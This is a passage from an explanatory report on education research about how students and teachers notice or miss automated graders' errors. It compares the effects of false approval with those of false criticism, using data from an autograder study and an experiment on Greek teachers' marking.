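The larger drop among women doesn't show that they were more gullible, because they may have used the chatbot more or known less statistics. The explanation is hard to judge without knowing how large the differences were, and a difference could easily arise by chance in a study that compares several groups among 177 people.

The reporting results are ambiguous in another way. Someone reading in a second language may notice an odd sentence but assume they misunderstood it. People with little experience of chatbots may not know that these programs invent things. Learners who trusted the chatbot less may have judged its replies better, or may just have been more suspicious of all of them.

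Tiffany Li, who led the statistics study, suggests that teachers might avoid the chatbot when students first learn a concept and introduce it later, when they know the basics and are revising for a test. This should reduce the harm, but students would lose the help when they most want it. Providing other sources doesn't seem to be enough, since the learners in Li's study already had a textbook and search engines.

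### False approval and false criticism

False approval reaches students who have just made a mistake, often because they don't understand something, while false criticism reaches students whose work is correct and who probably do understand. Models made both errors in the logic tests by Yasir and colleagues.

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of the two kinds of error. Students from an introductory computing course at the University of Illinois read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what the code did. An autograder marked each description right or wrong. It was a simple statistical model based on words and pairs of words, much cruder than an LLM, but it was about 87% accurate, which matched the course's teaching assistants. After every mark, students also saw sample answers that they could check the mark against.

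The analysis covered 29 students who did the task in an interview and 36 who did it in an online survey. To produce enough errors, Li and colleagues fixed the marks on four problems. Two always came back as right and two as wrong, whatever the student had written. Students then answered slightly altered versions of the problems, for example with "less than" changed to "greater than". These are the results from the interviews:

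| Student's answer | Mark | Cases | Student judged own answer accurately | Later answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 51 | 98% | 78% |
| Right | Wrong | 37 | 78% | 73% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 94 | 68% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 32% | 28% |

Students usually stood by their right answers when these were marked wrong. When a wrong answer was marked right, students believed the mark in about two-thirds of cases, even though they had sample answers that contradicted it.

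Signal detection theory helps to explain the difference. If agreeing with the mark counts as accepting it, students accepted 98% of the correct approvals and 68% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of −1.3. They accepted 68% of the correct criticisms and 22% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of 0.2. These figures are rough because they pool the answers of 29 people, but they suggest that students could tell true from false approval about as well as true from false criticism. Students accepted more of the false approvals because they were more willing to accept approval in general.

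In the survey, students weren't asked for their opinion of each mark, but could press a button to report a mistake. They reported only 2 of 52 false approvals, but 17 of the 36 students later said they had noticed errors without reporting them. Excluding these students, Li and colleagues estimated that survey participants recognised about 20% of false approvals, compared with 37% in the interviews. Reporting rates can evidently be much lower than detection rates.

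### Effects on later answers

Li and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each error affected students' chance of getting the altered problem right. The model adjusted for differences between students and questions, since the researchers could control the marks but not what students wrote.

| Error | Setting | Chance with a correct mark | Chance with a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
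| False approval | Interview | 40% | 29% |
| False approval | Survey | 37% | 16% |
| False criticism | Interview | 67% | 62% (not a significant difference) |
| False criticism | Survey | 67% | 36% |

The paper advises teachers to worry more about false approval than false criticism, although the largest drop in the survey came from false criticism. It bases this advice on what students wrote. Of the 23 wrong answers that followed false criticism, 22 still showed that the student understood the code. These students had often reworded a good answer until it was too vague to count as correct. After false approval, about 60% of the wrong answers repeated the original mistake or made it worse.

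When the autograder marked wrong answers as correct, it harmed students partly by giving them less reason to read the rest of the feedback. Students spent less time on the feedback after a positive mark, and one interviewee reported usually skipping the sample answers in that case. But even among students who spent equally long on the feedback, those marked right were less willing to admit a mistake. Some read the sample answers and decided that their own were "similar".

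The interviews may have protected students from false criticism because the interviewer made them explain why they thought their answer was right or wrong. This fits the finding by Tao and colleagues that students adopted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons.

Students also expected the wrong kind of error. On average, they believed that the autograder marked about a third of right answers wrong, but only about 11% of wrong answers right. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (2021) had found that students overestimated how often such a system marked right answers wrong.

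Even advice about a grader's mistakes can fail to mention that it may accept wrong answers. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) told one group of students how accurate a GPT-4 grader had been in tests. They also told the students that the grader was occasionally wrong, so they could try rewording an answer it marked wrong. The advice didn't mention wrong answers that the grader marked right. These students rated the grader's accuracy higher than a control group did, so the information, if anything, made them more confident in it.

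In programming, a single wrong result disproves the claim that a program is correct, whereas no number of successful runs can rule out a vague claim that it contains a bug. False approval should therefore be the easier error to expose, but a student has to look for the wrong result, and praise removes the reason to look. Automated feedback on writing has the same problem, and students have no test to run. For example, the students who wrote about roller coasters left most of PyrEval's false assurances unchallenged.

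LLM feedback may differ from a bare mark because a model usually explains its praise. The explanation might make false approval more convincing, or it might help a student notice the error. Li and colleagues favour more detail because it can help students notice errors. If the feedback says that an answer names the program's input and quotes the words that supposedly do so, a student can check whether they do.

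### When stronger students miss more

One result from the autograder study seems to contradict the idea that prior knowledge helps students recognise incorrect feedback. In the survey, students who expected an A in the course recognised an estimated 18% of false approvals, compared with 28% for those who expected a B or C.

Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers. This is plausible, because students could receive false approval only on problems they had got wrong. A strong student gets few problems wrong, and those may well be the ones where they firmly hold a mistaken belief. A weaker student who is used to being wrong may doubt a positive mark without knowing what the mistake is.

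Self-doubt can't be the whole explanation, though, because the weaker students were also somewhat better at recognising false criticism. The differences were small, and most participants expected an A, which left few weaker students to compare. A gap of ten points is therefore weak evidence, but it does suggest that a good course grade helps students judge feedback less than knowing the particular point does.

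In the survey, false approval reduced the stronger students' chance of a correct later answer from 45% to 19%, and the weaker students' chance from 24% to 11%. The stronger students started higher and lost twice as many percentage points, but both groups' chances fell by slightly more than half.

Recognising a mistake also doesn't help everyone equally. One interviewee, who got every problem wrong, agreed with the autograder by default because they couldn't tell whether it was right. Even when they accepted that their own answer was wrong, they gained little from the sample answers, and they said they would learn more by talking it through with a tutor.

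### Teachers checking AI marks

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether expert knowledge is enough to catch obvious errors. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which they said came from either a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8 points, and others saw one, which deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

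The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark.

| Proposed mark | From a colleague | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%, but made no significant difference for lenient marks. Teachers seem to have taken harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

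Some teachers may have departed from the fair mark on purpose. In their comments, several mentioned making allowances for illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life, and such a teacher might knowingly give more than 2 points. But this generosity doesn't explain why teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI.

The experiment can't show how much subject knowledge helps, because the list removed the need for it. It does show that people can defer to a wrong mark even when checking it takes only simple addition. When errors were less obvious, as in EduPanel, experienced teachers clearly objected to fewer than half of them. Their experience was far from a complete safeguard, although a programmer who can run the code might do much better than a teacher rating a video.

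A teacher who reviews AI marks before students see them will therefore miss some that are too harsh and some that are too lenient. Students can appeal against the harsh marks, and in the autograder interviews most students with right answers knew they were right. Appeals will correct few of the lenient marks, because students rarely see a reason to question them.
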